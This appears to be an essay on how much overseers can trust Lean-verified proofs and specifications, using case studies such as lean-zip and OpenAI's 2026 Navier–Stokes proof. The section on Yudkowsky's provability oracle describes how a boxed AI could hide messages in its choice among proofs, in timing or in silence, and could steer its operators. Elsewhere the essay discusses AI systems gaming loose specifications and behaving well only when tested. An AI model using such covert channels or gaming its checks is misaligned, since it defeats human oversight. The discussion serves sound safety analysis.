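A theorem that turns out weaker than expected does limited harm in mathematics. A mathematician working in Lean can use only what the theorem states, so if it is too weak for the next proof, Lean will reject that proof. A program has no such safeguard, because the people who run it get everything it does, including whatever the specification left open.

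lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, shows what can happen. One of its main theorems says that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

By itself, this theorem has gaps similar to those in the first sorting specification. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it, despite compressing nothing. It also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't establish how the decompressor handles damaged or malicious files. Other theorems cover some parts of the library, such as the standard coding method and the checksum.

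An April 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attack on the library by a Claude agent. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation from the code, because the agent might have given up if it knew the code was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see if any make it fail. In about 19 hours it made more than 105 million runs and found two faults.

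The first was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. Each archive records how much compressed data it holds. lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. Anyone who could send such a file to a service running lean-zip could shut the service down. The ordinary `unzip` program handles the same file without crashing.

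The second fault was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n* bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. But it kept the total as a 64-bit number, which returns to 0 when it reaches 2⁶⁴. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. Reading a file into that space could overwrite other parts of memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. A better specification of lean-zip wouldn't have removed it, because the proofs assume that the runtime works correctly.

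The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, which is encouraging, but the theorems may be only part of the reason. Lean rules out many memory errors even in programs with no proofs, and fuzzing mostly detects crashes, not wrong answers. Still, earlier testers of CompCert, a verified C compiler, similarly found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimization passes.

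An AI rewarded for meeting a specification has less reason than a human programmer to fill gaps in the specification sensibly. Few programmers would write a sorting routine that always returns an empty list, because they know what sorting is for. An AI in training will earn the same reward for such a routine, `emptySort`, as for a real one if both meet the specification, and `emptySort` is easier to write and to prove correct.

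### Ways to check a statement

The simplest precaution is for people to write the statement themselves. This stops a prover from choosing a convenient statement, but people also make mistakes. Contributors wrote the early entries in *Formal Conjectures* by hand, and reviewers who know both Lean and the mathematics must approve every addition. The maintainers have still had to correct 291 misstatements. In 140 of these, the formalizer had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis. Another 103 arose because people overlooked how Lean treats numbers or other objects.

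A statement is more trustworthy if someone published it before the proof existed and others have had time to criticize it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials. People could check the counterexample against the statement of the conjecture already in the collection. OpenAI used the collection's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem in the same way, although people have reported a mismatch in that formalization.

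Overseers can also test a specification before anyone proves anything about it. For a program, they can list some right and wrong outputs, as in the sorting table, and check that the specification accepts only the right ones. For a theorem, they can rule out vacuity by proving that at least one object satisfies all the hypotheses. They can prove simple facts that should follow from each definition. A one-line test that *x* + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of such polynomials. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements of this general kind, more than a quarter of the collection.

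Some tests are automatic. The proof assistant Isabelle has tools that search for counterexamples to a statement before anyone tries to prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote similar checks for Lean that also warn about risky subtractions and divisions. They ran the checks on 13 versions of five problem sets and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a formal certificate that something was wrong. These numbers can't be read as error rates, because the versions overlap and 208 of the certified faults came from a single problem set.

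AI provers are also good at testing formal statements, as their trivial solutions to Erdős problems show. An overseer could ask one AI system to find a useless or harmful program that satisfies the specification before asking another for the real one. If the search fails, the specification may still have a gap that the tester missed, or found but did not report.

Back-translation lets people who can't read Lean help check a formal statement, because they need only compare two English statements. In the textbook audit, though, it agreed with the direct comparison on only 73 to 78 percent of statements, so at least one of the methods was wrong about roughly a quarter of them. Back-translation can also miss errors. For example, a model may translate Lean's *a* − *b* as "*a* minus *b*", which looks right to someone who doesn't know that 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers in Lean.

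Language models can also look for mismatches directly, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems with known faults and asked about six kinds of error in each. It caught 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its objections were correct. That may still save work if people review every objection. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, relied mainly on AI agents to write and review its Lean statements. A later review removed Vaught's conjecture, a problem in logic, because its formal version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms.

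For important statements, two people can formalize the same claim separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If one had read "density" in problem 741 as exact density and the other as upper density, they would have discovered the ambiguity when the equivalence proof failed. As with two kernels, this check depends on the two attempts being independent, since two people who copy the same misprint from the literature can prove their versions equivalent without noticing the error.

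### When the statement is no longer short

Defenders of checked proofs can accept all of this and reply, as Miranda would, that reading a statement still takes far less work than reading a proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026), for example, describes an AI system that formalized two research papers on Erdős problems. The formalization contains 258 lemmas and theorems in 27,000 lines of Lean. A reader who wants to know what the system proved can concentrate on the seven main theorems and leave most of the rest to the kernel.

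The reply works best when the main theorems use only familiar ideas. One conjecture in *Formal Conjectures* says that vector bundles of rank 2 on projective spaces of dimension 7 or more split into simpler pieces. Its Lean statement is only five lines long, but it relies on definitions of a vector bundle, its rank, projective space and splitting, and a mistake in any of them could change the conjecture. Mathlib doesn't yet contain everything that such statements need, so the collection has 251 files of supporting definitions and lemmas. An overseer who relies on one of these statements also has to trust the definitions it uses.

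Definitions in Mathlib have usually been in use for years, and if one were badly wrong, many of the theorems that rely on it would probably have failed. But a definition that an AI has just written may have been used only in the proof it was written for. Joseph Myers, in the forum discussion Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, says that people need enough lemmas about a new definition to be confident that it means what its author intended. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow says that many experts will examine a formal statement of a famous conjecture, but he thinks the average referee would find it very hard to make sure that a Lean theorem matches an ordinary theorem in a preprint, even with an honest author.

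In Grechuk's discussion, Kim Morrison, who helps develop Lean, suggested a strict rule that anyone publishing an AI-generated proof should put the statement in its own file, which imports only Mathlib, adds no notation and ideally contains few or no definitions. If the statement needs new definitions, the author should first submit them to Mathlib for review. This is sensible for mathematics, though slow. Software specifications can hardly follow the rule, because they usually have to describe file formats, permissions or machines that no mathematical library covers. Amazon's Lean model of Cedar, for instance, is about a ninth as long as the real program, so reading the model instead of the program saves far less work than reading the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem instead of its proof.

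The textbook audit suggests that AI systems are also less reliable in such areas. Numerical analysis is largely missing from Mathlib, and 42 percent of the statements in OpenMath's formalization of it differed from the book, compared with 18 percent in RepoProver's formalization of algebraic combinatorics. Meek and colleagues think Mathlib's coverage is a plausible reason, but different AI systems wrote the two formalizations, so the comparison can't show whether coverage caused the difference. If they are right, AI systems make more mistakes in areas where an overseer has fewer trusted definitions to check the statements against.

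## What was checked, and what was not, in OpenAI's proofs of 2026

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, published on 8 September 2026, is the fullest test so far of how much an overseer can learn from a checked proof. The company released a Lean proof and a 166-page paper, and other people had already written a formal statement of the problem. An overseer can ask whether the Lean theorem has a valid proof, whether that theorem matches the problem mathematicians had posed, whether the paper is correct, and how the AI agents found the result. These questions have separate answers, and Lean's kernel can help answer only the first.

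### The claim

For a fluid that can't be compressed, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*,  ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity, or internal friction, and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law. The second means that the fluid keeps its volume.

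In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for determining whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The prize requires a proof of any one of four statements in the official description by Charles Fefferman of Princeton. Statement A is that smooth flows in infinite space last forever if no outside force acts, and statement B is the same for a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that flows can break down in those two settings, and both allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public collection of its Lean files, claims to prove C and D for every positive viscosity.

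The force has to be smooth because the problem would otherwise be easy. Anyone could pick a flow that speeds up without limit and use the first equation to calculate the force that produces it, but that force would usually become infinite too. Mathematicians wanted a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth, as happens in a much simpler equation. Suppose a speed *u* starts at 0 and obeys *u*′ = *u*² + 1, where the 1 is a constant outside force. The solution is *u* = tan *t*, which becomes infinite at *t* = π/2, or about 1.57, although the force never changes. Without the *u*² term, *u* would equal *t* and stay finite at every moment.

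Real fluids are much harder to treat, because viscosity tends to smooth the motion out. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that starts from rest, spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin. As its centre shrinks and speeds up, several terms in the equation grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth, and the total energy stays finite.

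A single flow that breaks down doesn't prove C, since another flow might start the same way under the same force and stay smooth. The paper therefore also needs a uniqueness result showing that any two solutions of the problem it constructs have the same velocity.

### How the agents found it

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies as agents, organised in groups. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

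Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a different model, took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

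The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) while solving the problem. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to finish, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Outsiders know about the process mainly from OpenAI's announcement. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on breakdown without a force, points out that OpenAI's own papers "describe no method".

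### The Lean theorem

OpenAI provides instructions for checking its files with comparator, so anyone can repeat the strictest of Lean's standard checks. Lean's developers fixed the three kernel bugs that OpenAI's models had found about two weeks before OpenAI finished the formalization. Such recent bugs are a good reason to check the files with several up-to-date kernels.

An accepted proof of this theorem also deserves more belief than the accepted disproof of the Collatz conjecture did, because the theorem was more plausible beforehand. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid who works on these equations, told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. Results about the Euler equations had since changed many people's minds. Even critics of OpenAI's written paper accept that the Lean proof establishes the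 theorem.

### The official problem

People had misstated this problem in Lean before. In a January 2026 discussion on the Lean community's forum (2026), someone claimed a result based on an existing formal statement of it. Tomas Skrivan remembered the statement as mostly AI-generated and thought it was wrong, partly because of how it represented the time a solution lasts. An error there can be serious because mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time, so a statement that asked only for a solution up to some finite time would be far easier to prove than A or B.

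Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, part of the Formal Conjectures collection, states all four options separately. Its notes show how many small decisions a formalizer has to make. For example, the official text requires the equation to hold from time 0 onward, but a rate of change at time 0 normally depends on what happened just before. The Lean version uses one that depends only on what happens afterward. The formalizer also has to take into account the corrections that come with the official text.

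Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". On 11 September the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

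But C and D may not be the question many people had in mind. Scientific American calls the outside force an "often-overlooked piece" of the problem. OpenAI's theorem can be faithful to the official text even though it leaves open the more natural question of whether a flow can break down without that force. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that one key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the claim.

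A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, soon received a clearer outside endorsement. Alpöge, working with Claude, released a Lean version on the same day as the 79-page paper. One day later, the Mathlib Initiative and the organization that develops Lean jointly certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, said people had not yet verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution with the same confidence.

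### The written paper

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof doesn't confirm OpenAI's paper, because the two proofs differ. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong.

They first show the problem with a school-level theorem that if *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product is −1, whereas *p*(0) is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean's acceptance showed that the theorem was true, but not that the written proof was correct.

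When an AI system revises its Lean file until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, the Lean proof can differ from the written argument, because the kernel doesn't compare the two. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns an equation *Nφ* = *F* on a torus, a square whose opposite edges join. The function *F* is given, *N* measures the rate of change in a fixed direction, and the task is to find *φ* and limit its size. Write ‖*G*‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that a function *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* takes. The two versions are then

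- paper: ‖*φ*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*φ*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that depend on *m* but not on *F*. The paper's version is stronger because it needs one derivative fewer, so the Lean theorem doesn't establish it.

The paper's argument for this bound nevertheless seems to be correct. It splits *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k* that is a pair of whole numbers. Because *F* has *m* + 4 controlled derivatives, the wave at *k* has size at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Solving for *φ* can increase this by a factor proportional to 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives by a factor proportional to |*k*|ᵐ, which leaves at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)⁻³. The number of frequencies at a distance of about *r* from zero is proportional to *r*, so together they contribute roughly *r* × *r*⁻³ = *r*⁻², and the sum of 1/*r*² over all *r* is finite. The Lean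 proof uses (1 + |*k*|)⁻⁴ or something similar, which is a faster decay than it needs. This doesn't affect the main theorem, because *F* is smooth and therefore has derivatives of every order.

The other difference is in the uniqueness result. Both proofs must limit the pressure's effect on the difference between two supposed solutions. The paper relies on a published theorem about the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses an easier property of the same operation but needs an extra derivative, so its bound also depends on how quickly the difference between the two solutions varies from place to place. The two bounds are hard to compare, but each is enough, in its own proof, to show that the solutions have the same velocity.

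Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help look for discrepancies, after telling it that they suspected a mistranslation. Such a leading prompt makes false alarms more likely, but they also say they checked both proofs by hand. From a preliminary look, they expect to find many more differences in OpenAI's Euler proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is in general even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for every input. But people can often tell that a particular program will stop, and the team was likewise able to compare a particular paper with a particular Lean proof.

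These differences matter to a mathematician who wants to use the stronger bound elsewhere, because that bound still depends on the written argument, but not to an overseer who only wants to know whether C is true. OpenAI describes its Lean files as formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers, which is fair for the main theorems but not for every lemma. Bastounis and colleagues reasonably want the paper to go through the same peer review as any other.

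### Who deserves the credit

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released AI-assisted proofs of several related results, including that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They had worked in a personal collaboration, using models from several companies, including OpenAI.

Both AI-assisted teams built on work by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, his former doctoral student. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa added together infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved by itself, to produce a flow that breaks down. The force for each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not. Both teams appear to have overcome that obstacle.

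OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress prompted its effort, and it recognizes their priority for the forced Euler result. Whether their unpublished work also reached OpenAI's system is still disputed. The pair had kept drafts in Codex, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on them, though he has said he doesn't know.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times reports that the company later said it had investigated and found that nothing Buckmaster typed into Codex could have affected the system, even through training data. This denial is much stronger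 than the first, but it relies on the company's investigation of itself.

Few people had tried to solve the prize problem by using an outside force, so readers may wonder why OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI says that it gave versions C and D to some groups of agents because it was trying every version of the problem, and that the agents could read stored web pages, which may have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. This innocent explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that the agents also benefited from the private drafts.

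The Lean proof would be equally valid either way. Comparing the two teams' written proofs might turn up a clue, such as the same unusual mistake in both. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, but even very different proofs could have started from the same hint. The agents' prompts and messages, along with records of the model's training data, would be better evidence. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. A mathematician deciding whether to do so needs to know how the company handles private drafts, which they can't learn from a proof about fluids.

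### Correct, but hard to learn from

Even mathematicians who believe the Navier–Stokes result say it has taught them little so far. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard, of Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said "The paper is not written for humans," but he thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

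Mathematicians wanted to learn more than whether C is true. Buckmaster hoped that insight into the equations would provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. Knowing only that C is true has no immediate practical use, since real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* gives the statement's title as "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" and describes it as a warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of the subject. Maynard, who signed it, said the episode could have demonstrated the power of collaboration but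 had become a "scrappy, messy battle". Ten days later OpenAI announced an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on reviewing and sharing results. The group, which includes Martin Hairer, who also signed the statement, has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues new results.

Machine checking may have made the rush worse. The blog Computational Complexity observes that people now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form anyone can follow. Buckmaster said that one of the papers he and Alpöge released in September "can only be described as AI slop". They had wanted more time to write it properly but felt they had to publish once word of their progress leaked.

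The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Maynard was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. But hardly any mathematician had doubted the hypothesis, so learning that it was true changed few minds. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said.

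Brian Conrad, of Stanford, called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, of the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge by comparing him to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book, without claiming to have written it. Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. If he is right, a checked proof may be a useful starting point for understanding, because people looking for a simpler argument will at least know that the theorem is true.

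### The ten August proofs, the October manuscripts and Yang–Mills

OpenAI had released ten other proofs around the start of August, all produced by an internal version of Astra. Each addressed a problem whose main result had not improved for at least ten years. OpenAI published Lean formalizations and said that each proof had cost less than $2,000 at the prices of an earlier model. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

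The missing number of attempts doesn't weaken the ten theorems, because a valid proof can't be right by luck. In a medical trial, hidden failures would make the published successes less believable, since some of them could be luck. The number does affect what an overseer can infer about the model, because a system that solves ten problems out of ten is much more capable than one that solves ten out of a thousand. It would also matter if some of the attempts could have been attacks on the checker.

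OpenAI did say how many problems it had given the model for its next release. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results, after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. That is roughly one group for every 11 problems. Nearly all the results each came from a single agent answering a single prompt, using on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company also published ten summaries of how the model had approached particular problems.

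Many of these manuscripts, but not all, came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said it would keep adding more. An overseer has to treat the two kinds differently. The Lean theorem is still proved even if the Navier–Stokes paper contains a mistake, but a mistake in a manuscript without a Lean proof may mean the result is false. Only someone who reads the argument closely is likely to find out.

For its next major result, OpenAI released the formal proof but withheld the written one. On 26 October it announced that an unreleased model had solved half of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium Prize problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The model had proved that the theory is mathematically consistent, but had not proved the other half, that the theory predicts no massless particles.

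OpenAI asked five outside physicists to check whether the Lean version corresponded to the official problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied that it did. No kernel can perform this check, and it was probably harder here than for a theorem about whole numbers, because the formal statement has to define what it means for such a theory to exist. The committee published about a million lines of Lean, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that OpenAI had neither shared the written proof nor explained why. Until OpenAI shares it, other mathematicians can't compare it with the Lean proof, the way Bastounis and colleagues did for Navier–Stokes.

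## How much of what an overseer needs can be stated as a theorem

The AI-generated proofs of 2026 answered questions that mathematicians had stated exactly, in some cases more than a century earlier. An overseer usually starts with a vaguer goal, such as a medicine that does no harm or a good reason to trust the next AI model. A checker can help only with the part of that goal that someone can state as a theorem.

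### An oracle that returns one bit

The most cautious way to use a distrusted AI is to learn nothing from it except whether it has proved a theorem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls such a device a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem in advance and give it to an AI sealed off from the world. The AI sends its proof to a checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Nobody reads the proof, and the operators then destroy the checker with thermite.

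Yudkowsky arrives at this design through an imaginary argument in which one person keeps adding restrictions to a question-answering AI and another keeps finding ways around them. Limiting the answer to a single bit isn't enough, because a hostile AI asked which of two policies is better can name the one that suits its own plans, and the people asking have no way to tell. But the AI can't make a sound proof checker output 1 for a theorem that has no proof.

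Discarding the proof as soon as the checker has verified it matters because the prover could otherwise use it to send a hidden message to a human reader, or to another AI that later trains on the proof. A theorem usually has many proofs, and the prover can encode a message in its choice among them. If a proof contains 100 places where either of two steps could come first, the prover can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ valid proofs, enough to hide a 100-bit message in the order of the steps. A kernel would accept every version, because every version is correct.

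The AI can still leak information by staying silent. If people submit 20 provable theorems, it can choose which ones to prove, which gives it about a million possible patterns of success and failure. If people then choose their next project according to what worked, the AI can influence that choice. It can also send a message through the timing of an answer. An answer that may arrive in any one of 1,024 seconds carries 10 bits, but the operators can prevent this by always waiting a fixed time before they look. They also have to block physical signals, such as radio waves from the circuits, and protect the checker itself, because a proof file can corrupt the program that reads it. Lean's developers fixed a memory fault of this kind in August 2026.

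Yudkowsky thinks the complete system might be safe, but he doesn't see how anyone could use it for something decisive, meaning an act that would protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems. Speeding up mathematics in general doesn't count. He says that MIRI's researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want and need only to learn whether it is provable. Most of their work is finding the right theorem. He estimates that if they had always had such an oracle, their field would be ahead by a week or a month, while some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead. They could also ask the AI to suggest theorems, but that would give it a lot of room to influence how people design later AI systems.

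His imaginary inventor proposes asking the oracle about the Riemann hypothesis. Hardly any mathematicians doubted it, so an answer of 1 alone would have achieved little. Nobody would have the proof that Alpöge and Claude released in 2026, and someone may still extract an explanation from that proof.

### Getting a design out of the box

A later proposal is meant to make the oracle useful enough for a decisive act. The checker could check certificates for any problem in NP, or question the AI in an interactive proof, instead of checking proofs in set theory. But learning that a good design for a machine exists is not much help to an overseer who needs the design itself.

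The proposal gets the design out by asking many yes-or-no questions. Take the number 8051 again, and suppose people want its smallest divisor greater than 1. Since 8051 is composite, this divisor is no larger than the square root, so it is at most 89. People ask whether there is a divisor between 2 and *k*, choosing each *k* in the light of the previous answer:

| *k* | Answer | Remaining candidates |
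|---|---|---|
| 45 | no | 46 to 89 |
| 67 | no | 68 to 89 |
| 78 | no | 79 to 89 |
| 84 | yes | 79 to 84 |
| 81 | no | 82 to 84 |
| 83 | yes | 82 and 83 |
| 82 | no | 83 |

The AI can't choose the result, because each question has only one correct answer. It must prove the "no" answers too, or it could hide a divisor by omitting it. For 8051, a complete factorization into primes would prove them. For many other NP problems, nobody knows of a short certificate for "no", so the proposal needs interactive proofs for those.

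The same method could extract a design for a machine or a program, one bit at a time. A design a million bits long would take about a million questions. To keep the AI from choosing among acceptable designs, people would ask for the shortest one, breaking ties alphabetically.

This rule stops the AI from picking a malicious design, but it doesn't guarantee a good one. The shortest program that meets a specification is likely to exploit whatever the specification left out. For example, the shortest routine whose output is always in order is probably something like `emptySort`, which returns an empty list for any input. The proposal includes the caveat that a design may be unsafe even if nobody chose it maliciously.

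The proposal also lists possible uses. Finding flaws in software, breaking ciphers and designing computer chips look feasible but not decisive. Designing molecular machines might be decisive if someone could specify them in terms of physics and chemistry, but the proposal leaves open whether that is possible.

The AI might still steer people here through silence, by withholding some designs so that they turn to others. According to the proposal, this could be fatal to the whole scheme. People could look for signs of it by running different AIs on problems of different estimated difficulty. They could also commit in advance to what they will ask after each possible answer. To do that, they would need to know beforehand which questions lead to a decisive act, and Yudkowsky thinks they lack that knowledge.

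### Guarantees about the physical world

A theorem about a physical machine has to include a description of the world the machine works in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems should write such a description, called a world model, and prove that their systems are safe according to it. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

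Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its precautions within a day. A deceptive system might also recognize a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, fewer than 0.4 percent failed per decade. The comparison supports modelling more than it supports proof, because bridge engineers rely on estimates and safety margins.

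Suppose an AI controls the heater of a tank that must never get hotter than 100 degrees. In the world model, the heater adds at most 3 degrees a minute when it is on, and the temperature never rises when it is off. Once a minute, the AI reads the temperature and switches the heater on only if the tank is at 95 degrees or below. If the tank starts at 95 or below, it can never pass 98, because one minute of heating adds at most 3 degrees and the heater stays off above 95. This proof covers every history the world model allows, including ones that nobody tested. But if a fault makes the real heater add 6 degrees in a minute, the tank can reach 101, even though the theorem is still true of the model.

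Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models to allow for more than can actually happen. If the model assumed the heater could add up to 10 degrees a minute, the AI would have to stop heating at 90. The tank would be cooler, but the guarantee would hold despite the fault. But no guarantee would be possible if the model allowed for every conceivable event.

In general, the verifier shows that if the world model *M* is right, the probability of harm is at most some small number *ε*. The overseer wants to know the probability of harm in the real world, for which

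Pr[harm] ≤ *ε* + Pr[*M* leaves out something that matters].

If *ε* is one in a million and the overseer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model leaves out something important, the bound is about 1 percent. A proof with *ε* at one in a billion would hardly improve it. Dalrymple and colleagues also let developers use many world models to represent their uncertainty, but this helps only if at least one is close enough to the truth.

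### What the critics say about world models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that mathematical proofs are about systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem illustrates this gap between proofs and the physical world, because it involves an infinite speed that no real fluid can reach.

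Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to make sure bugs in the onboard software wouldn't cause a failure. The tool didn't cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

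He thinks the most serious threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs accurate starting data. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A model that could tell whether a chatbot's answer will mislead voters might have to include the minds of everyone who could read it. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the biological proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't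 think it can replace other work on AI safety.

Supporters of the programme reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than theirs. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the specification may refer to the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on proving that failures never happen. The definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give supports this correction. But the probability still comes from the world model, so Dickson's main objection applies to it too.

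A more useful reply, from a comment on Dickson's post, is that overseers can ask narrower questions. To stop a machine from making smallpox DNA, its makers could have it compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and prove that it never produces anything on the list. They wouldn't have to simulate a human body, because whoever writes the list handles the biology. Such a theorem is about strings of letters, like the theorems about sorting, though it also assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. It wouldn't protect anyone from a pathogen that isn't on the list, and a capable AI might be able to design one.

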